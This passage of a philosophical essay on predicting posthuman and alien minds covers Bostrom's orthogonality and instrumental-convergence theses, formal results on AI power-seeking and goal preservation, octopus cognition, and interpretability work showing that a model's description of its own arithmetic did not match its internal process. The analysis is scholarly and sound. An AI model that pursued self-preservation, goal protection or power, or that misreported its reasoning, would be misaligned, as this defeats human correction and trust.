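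Schwitzgebel and Pober withdraw their assumption for systems designed to mimic the superficial signs of consciousness. That exception doesn't apply to the traders in Economics 2.0, who would have no need to mimic anything. But Bostrom's scenario suggests another exception, in which competition has removed consciousness because it used too many resources. That would explain why we are conscious and the traders are not, so our being conscious would no longer look like luck.

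### Bakker's short-sighted aliens

In *On Alien Philosophy*, the novelist and philosopher R. Scott Bakker argues that intelligent aliens would misunderstand their own minds in much the way humans do, because they too would have evolved.

The blog Conscious Entities (2015) describes an argument about imagined aliens called Thespians, which begins with astronomy. The Thespians' senses evolved to find food and mates and to detect predators, so their own planet would seem to them to stand still. Aristotle had a good argument that the Earth doesn't move. If it did, the stars should shift relative to one another, as trees and houses do for someone on a moving train. He saw no shift and could not have imagined that the stars were too far away for him to see one, so he had no way of noticing that he lacked this crucial information.

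Bakker thinks the same thing happens when a mind examines itself. Thespians would live in groups and need to predict one another, but they couldn't observe what went on in one another's brains. Evolution would give them shortcuts, such as attributing motives, that worked well without this information. When they applied these shortcuts to themselves, they would still get useful results but have no idea where the results came from. They might then conclude, as many human philosophers have, that the mind is separate from matter.

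Bakker (2017), in *From Scripture to Fantasy*, supports this with a finding reported by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. When patients look back on a painful medical procedure, their ratings of the total pain depend on how bad it was at its worst and at the end, not on how long it lasted. Bakker asks why anyone should trust reflection to reveal the nature of experience if memory leaves out something as basic as duration. He expects reflection to be "blind to its own blindness". Metzinger's account, in which the brain cannot recognise its self-model as a model, has a similar consequence.

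Conscious Entities argues that the damage is smaller than Bakker thinks. People can catch a ball without knowing how their brains track it, and they can understand one another without a correct theory of how they do it. Scientists can also correct mistaken ideas about the mind by studying it from outside, as astronomers eventually corrected Aristotle. Bakker largely agreed in the comments, but he expected the social effects to be worse because he thinks everyday ways of understanding people work only as long as nobody brings in the underlying causes.

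A commenter objected that if minds are badly equipped to analyse thinking, nobody could be sure that Bakker was right. He answered that people can't tell what stars are made of with the unaided eye either, but they can find out with help. Footnotes2Plato's *Unnecessary Mechanism* (2013), a reply to an earlier statement of Bakker's theory, begins with the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's joke about scientists whose purpose is to prove that they have no purposes. Bakker has to explain what the joke points out, but it doesn't refute him. He accepts that people interpret one another in terms of purposes, but denies that this interpretation correctly describes what happens in the brain.

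Rick Searle makes a better objection in *Do Extraterrestrials Philosophize?* (Utopia or Dystopia). Chinese and Western philosophers have concentrated on different questions, although their brains have the same limitations. Blindness to how the brain works therefore cannot by itself determine which problems philosophers find puzzling, even among humans. Searle also thinks Bakker's aliens aren't weird enough, because humans seem to have reached technological civilisation by a route too accidental for others to repeat.

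Bakker's prediction is weaker still for designed beings. Engineers could give a machine a detailed record of its own processing, which no human brain has. The machine would probably still not know everything about itself, since even a hyperplastic agent could not simulate itself completely. But what a posthuman didn't know about itself would depend on its design, so we have no particular reason to expect it to share our illusions.

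### Light and heat

Some physical limits apply to evolved and designed minds alike. No signal travels faster than light, so a mind the size of the Earth could not coordinate its opposite sides in less than:

12,742 km ÷ 299,792 km per second ≈ 0.043 seconds

Light takes about 43 milliseconds to travel the diameter of the Earth, not much longer than some signals take to cross a human brain. An Earth-sized mind could therefore in principle think as a single thing at roughly human speed. But if its parts ran a million times faster than a brain, a 43-millisecond delay would be like a 12-hour one. Each region would do a great deal of thinking before a signal arrived from the far side, and the whole might behave more like a society than a person. For the delay to be proportional to a 20-millisecond delay in a human brain, such a fast mind could be no more than about six metres across.

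The other limit concerns energy. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is:

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

A human brain uses about 20 watts. A machine with the same power supply could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second at that temperature.

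Large minds also have trouble getting rid of heat, because volume grows faster than surface area. A sphere the size of the Earth with its surface at room temperature radiates at most about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ watts. A mind of that size with the Earth's mass, generating heat throughout, could use only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ watts per kilogram. The human brain uses about 14 watts per kilogram, about 350 million times as much. A planet-sized mind would therefore have to be mostly idle, mostly empty or extremely efficient.

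Designers could cool a computer to 3 kelvin, where the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is a hundredth of that at room temperature. Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information, and the physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle work without erasing anything along the way. But a mind with a finite memory that kept observing the world would eventually have to erase something to make room.

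These limits tie any mind's speed to its size and its memory to its energy supply, but they don't determine what the mind would value or whether it would feel anything. Landauer's formula, for example, includes the temperature but not the meaning of the erased bit. At a given temperature, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is therefore the same whether it belonged to a draft of a symphony or a plan for dismantling a planet.

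## What can be predicted from goals alone

Physics leaves open what a mind would value, but people may be able to predict some of an agent's behaviour without knowing its values. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that intelligent agents with very different aims would need many of the same things to achieve those aims. If he is right, people could predict some of a posthuman's conduct even if its aims made no sense to them.

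### Intelligence without human aims

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent, however clever or stupid, could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning one it pursues for its own sake. A highly intelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. An artificial mind need not care about food, injury or offspring, though an evolved alien probably would.

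Bostrom's thesis implies that a highly intelligent machine could pursue a goal as pointless as counting sand. The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, so on his view the machine could learn every fact and go on counting. Bostrom doesn't need Hume to be right, because a strong enough desire could override whatever the machine's beliefs moved it to do. He also leaves open whether the machine would be fully rational. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning his week. People who believe in objective moral truths can therefore accept the thesis if they allow that a being could plan well without grasping those truths.

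Bostrom adds some minor exceptions. A very simple system couldn't hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent being with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely in the agents that people or machines will build.

The orthogonality thesis supports Roden's warning against assuming that posthumans would share human values. Bostrom even allows for powerful systems too alien to have clear counterparts of beliefs and desires. But he thinks there are at least three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent would do:

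- **Design.** If its designers succeed in giving it a stable goal, people can expect it to pursue that goal.
- **Inheritance.** A mind copied from a human brain may keep the original's motives, although the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them.
- **Convergent reasons.** Some things are useful for almost any goal, so people can expect the agent to seek them whatever it wants.

Predictions based on design and inheritance require knowing where the agent came from. They would work best for the first posthumans and less well for distant descendants that had redesigned themselves many times. Predictions based on convergent reasons don't depend on the agent's history, so they matter most for what humans can know in advance.

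### Common means to different ends

Bostrom developed an idea of Steve Omohundro's. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), from Omohundro's website, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot has a reason to acquire computing power, which it needs to choose its moves, and money, which would buy it chess books and tutors.

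Bostrom lists five such means:

- self-preservation, because an agent that still exists later can go on working towards its goal;
- stable final goals, because a future self with the same goal is more likely to pursue it;
- better cognition, because better decisions usually serve the goal better;
- better technology, because it produces more of what the agent wants from the same materials;
- resources, because matter and energy are useful for almost any project.

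Each of these predictions has exceptions. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. An agent might similarly give up some of its intelligence if the resources it used would serve the agent's goals better elsewhere. It might also deliberately change its final goals. For example, if others could inspect its goals, it could win their trust by coming to value keeping its promises as an end in itself.

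Even self-preservation might look unfamiliar in software agents that could copy themselves and exchange memories and skills, because they might have little reason to protect any particular body or personality. Bostrom suggests that a population of them could resemble a "functional soup", in which goals would distinguish individuals better than bodies or memories would. Observers who expected each process to protect itself as an animal does would then be wrong, even if the agents' goals survived.

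Bostrom also moves quickly from what would help an agent to what the agent would do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these claims. He gives the example that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Agents usually have several goals, and a means to one can conflict with another. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises the more basic question of what it is for a means to "promote" a goal. A means might do so by making the goal more likely to be achieved, or by fitting the goal in some other way. He argues that neither account supports the more alarming versions of Bostrom's thesis.

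### One outcome or three

A small example shows how someone could predict a choice without knowing what the agent wants. Suppose an agent can turn left, which leads to outcome A, or right, where it can later choose between B, C and D. We know nothing about its tastes, so we treat every ranking of the four outcomes as equally likely. There are 4! = 24 rankings, and A comes top in 3! = 6 of them. The agent turns right in the other 18, so:

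P(right) = 18/24 = 3/4

If there is one outcome on the left and k on the right, and each is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the agent goes right with probability k/(k + 1), which is 99 per cent for 99 outcomes. The agent doesn't have to value freedom for this to hold, because its favourite outcome is more likely to be on the side with more outcomes.

Costs can remove the advantage. Suppose the agent values each outcome independently at a random number between 0 and 1, and turning right costs it c on the same scale. Then:

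P(right) = 3/4 − c + c⁴/4

If the cost c is 0.25, a quarter of the whole range of values, the probability is about 0.501, so a cost of this size is enough to make the two turns about equally likely.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved much more general results of this kind. They used Markov decision processes, which are models with a set of states, actions that move an agent between states with fixed probabilities, and a reward for each state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 determines how much later rewards count. They defined the power of a state s as:

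POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the greatest total reward an agent could expect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose the agent in the example stays forever in the outcome it reaches, and its reward for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1. A dead end then has a power of 1/2, and a junction that leads to three outcomes has a power of 3/4, the average value of the best of three.

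To prove results about "most" goals, Turner and colleagues considered every way of reassigning each reward function's rewards to different states. They proved that if the possibilities after one action include a relabelled copy of those after another, and the agent can reach each set of possibilities only through the corresponding action, then at least as many reassignments favour the first action as favour the second. They also proved that agents that care only about their long-run average reward tend to avoid ending up in any particular dead end. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best to avoid an early death, even if they are unrelated to the game's usual score.

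The proofs cover only environments with finitely many states, in which the agent always knows which state it is in and acts optimally. Turner and colleagues point out that real agents rarely meet these conditions, and say their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. They also give an example in which the action that leads to more power is best for only a third of randomly drawn goals, because for the rest it is a detour.

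Thorstad objects that results of this kind depend on how people count outcomes. Suppose designers replace an AI system's single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of states that the system can never leave and where it only counts sheep. Because Dreamland contains more states than the outside world, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If that seems absurd because the sheep-counting states are so alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent would want.

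He also points out that an agent acts on the values it has, so what it would do if someone shuffled them tells us little about it. This is clearly right when we know the agent's values. We don't know posthumans' values, but that doesn't justify treating all the reassignments as equally likely, because their goals would come from design, inheritance or selection among competing designs, none of which assigns values at random.

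### What random desires predict

Even if goals were random, the predictions might be weak. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes we have no reason to expect her to value any possible world more than another. In a single choice between two acts, however different they are, she is equally likely to prefer either. In a single choice between n acts, the probability that she prefers any given one is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, or 25 per cent when there are three. Gallow gets this result partly because he allows Sia to care about what she does as well as what comes of it. If she loves calculating the digits of pi, she may not want to stop in order to gather resources.

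These even odds are consistent with the three-in-four result because the agent at the junction has a further choice to make, so it compares A with the best of B, C and D. Gallow finds the same bias when Sia can take one prize today or wait and choose from later ones. He also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance and, in many decisions, one towards keeping her present desires.

The bias towards keeping desires works like the junction. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make her choose the first prize. She can then reach three worlds, one in which she changes her desires and gets the first prize, and two in which she keeps them, one for each prize. If she values these worlds independently and at random, there is a two-in-three chance that her favourite is one in which she keeps her desires.

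Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. A bias towards having more choices later can favour risking death. If Sia, Gallow's hypothetical agent, can either end the game safely or play Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again each time she survives, playing leads to more possible choices. Improving her cognition may also leave more to chance, since she can't foresee what a cleverer version of herself would do.

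In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends more of Bostrom's idea. He measures power by the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one situation offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival usually gives an agent more power in this sense, because a living agent can get roughly the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and then Tarsney's comparison may not apply.

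He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and always predict which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one situation the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other three equally likely. In the other it can raise the probability of any one to 1/2 and leave the rest at 1/6 each. The better situation depends on whether the agent is easy to please:

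| Agent | Expected value if it can rule out one outcome | Expected value if it can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

We would therefore have to know something about the agent's goals to predict which situation it would choose. The main exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any agent of the kind Tarsney describes would find it attractive, unless the agent could already expect to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. So his account predicts most about a posthuman with a good chance of almost complete control, and much less about one with many equally powerful neighbours.

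### Whether rational agents must maximise anything

Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected utility, which means they give each outcome a number and choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average. A common argument for expecting this is that other agents would accept sure losses, so training or competition would eliminate them. Tarsney is sceptical of this argument and cites the philosopher Elliott Thornley among its recent critics.

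An agent can avoid sure losses without maximising anything. For example, it might prefer a lake house with a jetty to the same house without one, but have no preference between either of these and a house in a forest. No utility function fits these preferences, because the forest house would need the same value as both versions of the lake house, and the version with the jetty must have a higher value than the one without.

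A trader might persuade the agent to swap the lake house with the jetty for the forest house, and then the forest house for the lake house without the jetty, so that the agent loses the jetty and gains nothing. But the agent can prevent this by refusing anything it likes less than something it has already given up. Such an agent would need no protection from competition, and it might turn left at the junction because it didn't prefer any outcome on the right to A. Bostrom makes a similar concession about inconsistent beliefs, which do an agent little harm if it never meets anyone clever enough to exploit them.

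Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They argue that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. This seems right about goals that fade. But an agent that chooses to drop a goal does so while it still has it, and if it chooses by expected results, it will usually count the loss as a reason not to. The prediction that agents protect their goals therefore applies to agents that plan in this way, not to every rational being.

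### What a general agent must contain

Richens and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if it performs well enough across a varied enough set of simple goals, including goals with several steps. The proof applies to agents that receive a goal and then choose actions to achieve it. To perform well enough, an agent must keep its regret, the gap between how well it does and how well the best possible agent would do, below a certain limit.

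The proof works by recovering the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent can choose between two goals, one that a sticky door opens at least seven times in ten pushes and the other that it opens fewer than seven times. A competent agent will choose the goal it is more likely to achieve. By repeating the choice with numbers other than seven, an observer can work out roughly how likely the door is to open. Enough choices of this sort would reveal how the whole environment behaves.

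The original theorem covers a finite environment that the agent can fully observe and where it can get from any state to any other. The error in the recovered model shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n measures how much planning the goals require, so the error halves when the goals require four times as much planning. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to reconstruct a model.

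In the theorem, having a "world model" means only that the agent's way of choosing actions contains the information needed to simulate its surroundings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for many things, including simulators and programs that generate video. An agent with a world model in the theorem's sense might have no inner picture of the world, no language and no experience. If Davidson is right that belief requires language, a speechless posthuman would have no beliefs, but it might still have to predict the results of its actions correctly.

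The theorem also bears on whether people could interpret such an agent. Richens and colleagues recover an agent's model from its behaviour and goals, while inverse reinforcement learning recovers its goals from its behaviour and a model. Someone with only the behaviour could use neither method. People who met a disconnected posthuman might be unable to give it goals and ask for its choices, so they could know that it contained a model without being able to extract it.

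### Posthumans with and without lasting goals

These results don't conflict with unbounded posthumanism, because they don't apply to every posthuman. The theorem about world models covers agents that can achieve many different goals. A synthetic organism that maintained itself by a few fixed routines could have functional autonomy without that ability. Instrumental convergence requires lasting goals, and Roden's hyperplastic agent, which can rewrite any part of itself, might not keep any.

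The agent at the junction turns right because it expects its later self to choose the outcome it wants now. If its desires instead change unpredictably after the turn, then by its present standards it will get B, C or D at random. The average of three random values is as likely to be below the value of A as above it, so the probability that the agent turns right falls from three in four to one in two. Tarsney explicitly assumes that his agents are certain their utilities will not change.

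Omohundro and Roden therefore expect very different things of agents that can redesign themselves. Omohundro thought almost all such systems would protect their goals from modification. Roden thinks a hyperplastic agent could not foresee what it would want after a change. If Roden is right, an agent that already had goals would usually have a strong reason not to become hyperplastic, since its later self might abandon them. If he is wrong, the agent could foresee the effects of a change, so it could redesign itself freely and keep its goals, and the results would apply to it. In both cases, agents with goals seem unlikely to turn themselves into the kind of agent Roden describes, although hyperplastic agents might arise in some other way.

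If the hyperplastic agent's Agenda, which includes staying alive, stays the same however the agent alters itself, it functions partly as a lasting goal. People could then expect the agent to secure energy, materials and perhaps spare copies of itself, even if they could never say what it believed. If the Agenda can change too, people could no longer predict this on the same basis, but Roden would also lose his reason for saying that the agent doesn't alter itself at random.

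Predicting that posthumans will preserve themselves adds little, because Roden's definition already requires them to maintain themselves. The other predictions apply best to a single agent that has lasting goals and plans far ahead, such as an AI system that had learned to run its own factories. A faithful copy of a human mind might also plan ahead, but its behaviour would probably be easier to predict from its inherited scruples than from calculations about random desires. The behaviour of a swarm whose parts had no common goal might be impossible to predict from goals, even if each part worked reliably.

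## Evidence from animals and from present AI systems

Predicting behaviour from goals fails for things that have no goals, and people readily see goals where there are none. They also make the opposite mistake of denying abilities to animals or machines that work differently from humans. Anyone who uses existing nonhuman minds as evidence about posthumans has to allow for both mistakes.

### A bully made of cardboard

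Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, describe a film of about two and a half minutes that they made by moving pieces of cardboard a little between exposures. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. Three groups of undergraduate women each watched the film twice:

- 34 women wrote down what happened, with no further guidance;
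- 36 women followed an instruction to interpret the movements as the actions of people, and answered ten questions;
- 44 women followed the same instruction but saw the film in reverse, and answered four of the questions.

Of the 34 women given no guidance, 33 described living beings, usually people but in two cases birds. Nineteen told a connected story, often about two men fighting over a woman. The remaining woman used almost only geometric terms, but called the large triangle "he" near the end. Of the 36 women who answered ten questions, 35 described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar, and 33 said the disc went into the house out of fear or for protection.

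Heider and Simmel traced these descriptions to simple features of the movements. The door moved only when a shape was touching it, whereas the shapes also moved on their own, so viewers saw the shapes as pushing the door. Viewers relied more on context to infer motives. A shape that enters a house might be hiding, chasing someone or looking for something, and viewers chose between these based on what happened just before and after. Nearly all the women who saw the film in reverse still described human actions, but their stories varied much more. One woman saw a man escaping from a cell that represented Fate, and another saw a father arguing with a mother over their child.

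The women may have described the film as people describe a cartoon, without believing that cardboard has feelings, and Heider and Simmel were not testing whether their interpretations were correct. More than 3,000 later works cite the study, but many researchers went on using the same film, as *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* points out, so the evidence is narrower than readers might infer from that number. Still, 35 out of 36 people agreed about the character of a triangle, so if observers of a posthuman all agreed about what it wanted, their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

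People who rely on the same cues could also overlook an agent that lacks them. The shapes seemed alive because they started and stopped by themselves at about the speed of a person or an animal. Arthur, the imagined dog-like alien, would have given his observers none of these cues if he had solved his problem through slow changes in his own chemistry.

### Holding others to a standard people do not meet

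Comparative psychologists have long had a rule against overestimating animals' minds. Morgan's Canon, named after the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan, forbids explaining an action by a higher mental process if a lower one would explain it fairly. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that the rule does not protect against a bias he calls anthropofabulation, the tendency to define a mental ability by an exaggerated idea of how well humans perform and then find that animals lack it.

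His main example is the dispute over whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, the ability to represent what others perceive or think. Both sides accept that chimpanzees respond well to what a rival can see when competing, but mostly fail when they have to cooperate. Some researchers count success in competition as enough to show a theory of mind. Sceptics such as Penn and Povinelli require an ability to reason about mental states in very different situations. More experiments cannot settle this, because the two sides disagree about what the term means. Povinelli has conceded that people don't rely on this ability in most of their everyday dealings, so most human social life doesn't meet the sceptics' standard either.

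Buckner adds that an unreliable judgement need not come from a poor mind. Suppose a low-ranking animal has to decide whether to run from a dominant one, and being attacked would cost it 100 times as much as running away. If p is the probability of an attack, running is the better choice whenever:

100p > 1, that is, p > 1/100

An animal that follows this rule will often run when there is no danger. An experimenter who counted its false alarms might conclude that it could not recognise anger, although it was weighing the risks correctly.

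Philosophers who say that every agent must be able to justify its actions run a similar risk, since people often act without justifying themselves to anyone. Critics of AI can make the same mistake. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* observes that researchers examine the performance of artificial systems very sceptically but seldom examine how they chose and scored the human comparison.

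Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, identify two forms of this bias in work on large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. The first is to assume that a model that fails a test must lack the ability being tested. In one study, humans did better than the models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses, but the humans had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the test. When another researcher added a few examples before the questions, the models did as well as the humans or better. The second form, "mechanistic chauvinism", is to assume that a model has not really mastered a task if it succeeds by a method humans don't use.

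This charge could excuse any failure, since someone can always blame the test. Millière and Rathkopf reduce that danger by asking whether a failure originates in the parts of the system that produce its successes. Researchers can sometimes find out by examining the system's internal workings. People could apply that standard to a posthuman only if it let them examine it and they knew which task it was trying to do.

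### Intelligence spread through eight arms

The ancestors of octopuses and vertebrates separated almost 550 million years ago, according to *On the importance of integrating comparative anatomy and One Health perspectives*. Octopuses can nevertheless learn to find their way through a maze or unscrew the lid of a jar for a reward, using a nervous system quite unlike a human one. *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms* reports that about 330 million of an octopus's roughly 500 million neurons lie outside the brain, or about two for every one inside it. Olson, Schulz and Ragsdale (2024), in *Neuronal segmentation in cephalopod arms*, put the ratio at four to one for the nerve cords of the arms alone, perhaps because they count fewer structures as part of the central brain.

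Each octopus arm has its own nerve cord, which resembles a spinal cord, and hundreds of suckers that can move independently. An octopus looking for food often uses its eyes to choose a likely spot, then feels around in the crevices with its arms, which can detect and seize prey that it can't see. Much of the control is local, and a severed arm behaves almost like an attached one. *In vivo electrophysiology recordings and computational modeling can predict octopus arm movement* reports that the number of nerve impulses recorded from a detached arm in the tenth of a second after a touch predicted how the arm would move.

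The brain also seems to lack some of the information in the arms. *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* describes experiments in which octopuses failed to learn to distinguish objects by weight. They also had trouble distinguishing simple shapes by touch if the surfaces were grooved. One explanation is that the suckers register how far a surface bends them, but information about each sucker's position stays in the arm. A tester who assumed that any animal able to hold an object can judge its weight would mistake the failure with weights for stupidity.

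But the arms are not fully independent of the brain. In another experiment, octopuses reached into a two-branched maze and came to prefer the side that held the reward. The brain must therefore have some representation of an arm's direction and some control over it, though researchers still disagree about how much.

Researchers disagree even more about octopus experience. Carls-Diamante (2022), in *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?*, suggests that if octopuses are conscious, an arm might have its own field of consciousness. This assumes that the structure of an animal's consciousness matches that of its nervous system. By contrast, *Cephalopod Behavior* describes lobes of the octopus brain that combine signals from the whole body, somewhat as the mammalian cortex does, which could support a single field. The behaviour of severed arms does little to settle the matter. A human spinal cord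 can pull a hand away from a hot stove before the person feels pain, and few people conclude that the spinal cord has experiences.

The octopus shows that intelligent behaviour does not require a brain that directs the body as closely as ours does. It is a mild version of the swarm that Roden imagined, drawing on Metzinger's theory, in which the parts act without a clear central self. People can still understand much of what an octopus does, because it looks for food and avoids danger as they do.

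### What people expect from a model's successes

People's habits of interpretation affect which tasks they give AI systems. Someone who sees a colleague solve a difficult equation will trust her with an easy sum. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied whether such reasoning works for language models. They collected about 19,000 examples of how people changed their expectations about a model's performance on one question after seeing it get another right or wrong. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections.

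People generalised consistently enough for a program to predict their generalisations, but the models' abilities did not follow the pattern people expected. As a result, more capable models, such as GPT-4, could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, especially when mistakes had serious consequences.

For example, suppose a weak model gets 90 per cent of easy questions right and 10 per cent of hard ones. People notice its failures and use it only for easy questions, so it is right 90 per cent of the time. A stronger model gets 90 per cent of easy questions right and 70 per cent of hard ones. People who have seen it solve some hard questions use it equally for both kinds, so it is right only 80 per cent of the time.

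Models have improved greatly since 2024, and users have had time to adjust, so the size of the effect then is a poor guide to its size now. The cause of the effect may last longer. People know which human abilities go together because they have met many humans, but they have no such experience with a new kind of system, and each generation of models may combine abilities differently from the last.

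### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found that one of its smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, does addition differently from the way it describes. In an article on the research site Transformer Circuits Thread, they traced how the model added 36 and 59. They looked for "features", patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognisable properties, such as a number ending in 9.

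The model used two routes at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other computed the last digit, which had to be 5 because the two numbers ended in 6 and 9. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the estimate narrows the sum to 88 through 97, the answer must be 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They found no sign that it had done this. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that this is because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without that guide.

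The researchers also found that the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active when the model completed tables of astronomical measurements and when it worked out the year of a journal from the volume number. In one case, the model had to predict the year 1995 for volume 36 of a journal. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two 9s, the prediction changed to 1998, which ends in the same digit as the sum of 9 and 9. A memorised list of sums would not be useful in so many settings, so these results make it hard to maintain, as a mechanistic chauvinist would, that the model can't really add.

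The method captures only part of what the model computes, and in 2025 people needed several hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. A model's explanation of its own reasoning can also be accurate. Anthropic's researchers found that when the model worked out the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched its internal ones.

People are also often wrong about how their own minds work, as Bakker and Metzinger both argue, and Roden thinks that even the structure of their experience may be hidden from them. But someone who says she carried the 1 usually did, so we can use her explanation to predict that her mistakes will mostly occur in sums that involve carrying. We can't predict this from the model's explanation, because its rough estimate could be wrong in any sum.

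Bakker calls a situation like this a "crash space", where our usual ways of understanding one another seem to apply but no longer work. Those ways evolved among speakers with similar brains, so listeners could take that similarity for granted. Roden and Bakker both conclude that fluent speech no longer shows that the speaker has a mind like ours.

The case also bears on Brandom's account of thought. The model's answer is a good justification, since carrying the 1 does show that the sum is 95, but it is a false description of how the model reached that sum. A posthuman might therefore give and assess reasons as well as any human, and so meet the demand that every agent be able to use language and justify itself, yet people could still learn very little from its reasons about how it worked or where it would go wrong.

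### Networks that group things alike

Some research suggests that artificial minds may be less varied than this. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains it, the hypothesis is that AI models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if they have different designs or learn from different kinds of data, such as pictures and text. If every capable system had to arrive at this shared representation, people would know something about posthuman minds in advance.

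A network represents each picture or sentence as a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in space. To compare two networks, they can give both the same n items, find each item's k nearest neighbours in each network, and see how many neighbours match:

overlap = (1/n) × Σ |Nₐ(i) ∩ N_b(i)| / k

Here Nₐ(i) and N_b(i) are the sets of item i's k nearest neighbours in networks a and b. If k is 10 and three of the ten nearest neighbours of a beagle photograph are the same in both networks, the overlap for that photograph is 0.3. With 1,001 items, chance would give an average of 0.01. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment, compare the similarities between all items at once.

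In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues questioned the evidence for that hypothesis. Researchers often compare all the layers of two networks and keep the best score, so larger networks, which have more layers to compare, can score higher by luck. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items to measure what scores chance would produce. Once they corrected for chance, the overall measures of similarity no longer rose much with model size, but the overlap between neighbours still did. So larger models agree more about which items are most alike, but not about how far apart the items are.

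Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute this correction in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They show that correcting the best score across layers can itself remove the rising trend, so we don't yet know whether the models' representations are converging as a whole.

The meaning of this agreement is even less certain. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On centred kernel alignment, a measure of how similar two models' representations are, where 1 is a perfect match, untrained models scored 0.864 with one another and trained models only 0.612. Much of the similarity therefore seems to come from shared design rather than from learning about the same world. The models were also most alike in how they processed the input, and on hard problems that they failed to solve. Chance can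 inflate this measure, so these figures also need some caution, but they are a reason not to treat similar representations as similar reasoning.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, and extends it to the human brain, but finds no consensus about what the representations converge towards. It might be the structure of the world or the structure of human records of it. People took the photographs used as training data, mostly of things that interested them, and wrote the training texts in languages that already group things in human ways. A network trained on the echoes that bats hear might group objects quite differently.

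The results give some support to Minsky's argument that there are only a few efficient ways to think. However, they concern how systems sort what they perceive, and two agents could agree completely about which animals resemble dogs but treat dogs in entirely different ways.

### Shanahan's map of possible minds

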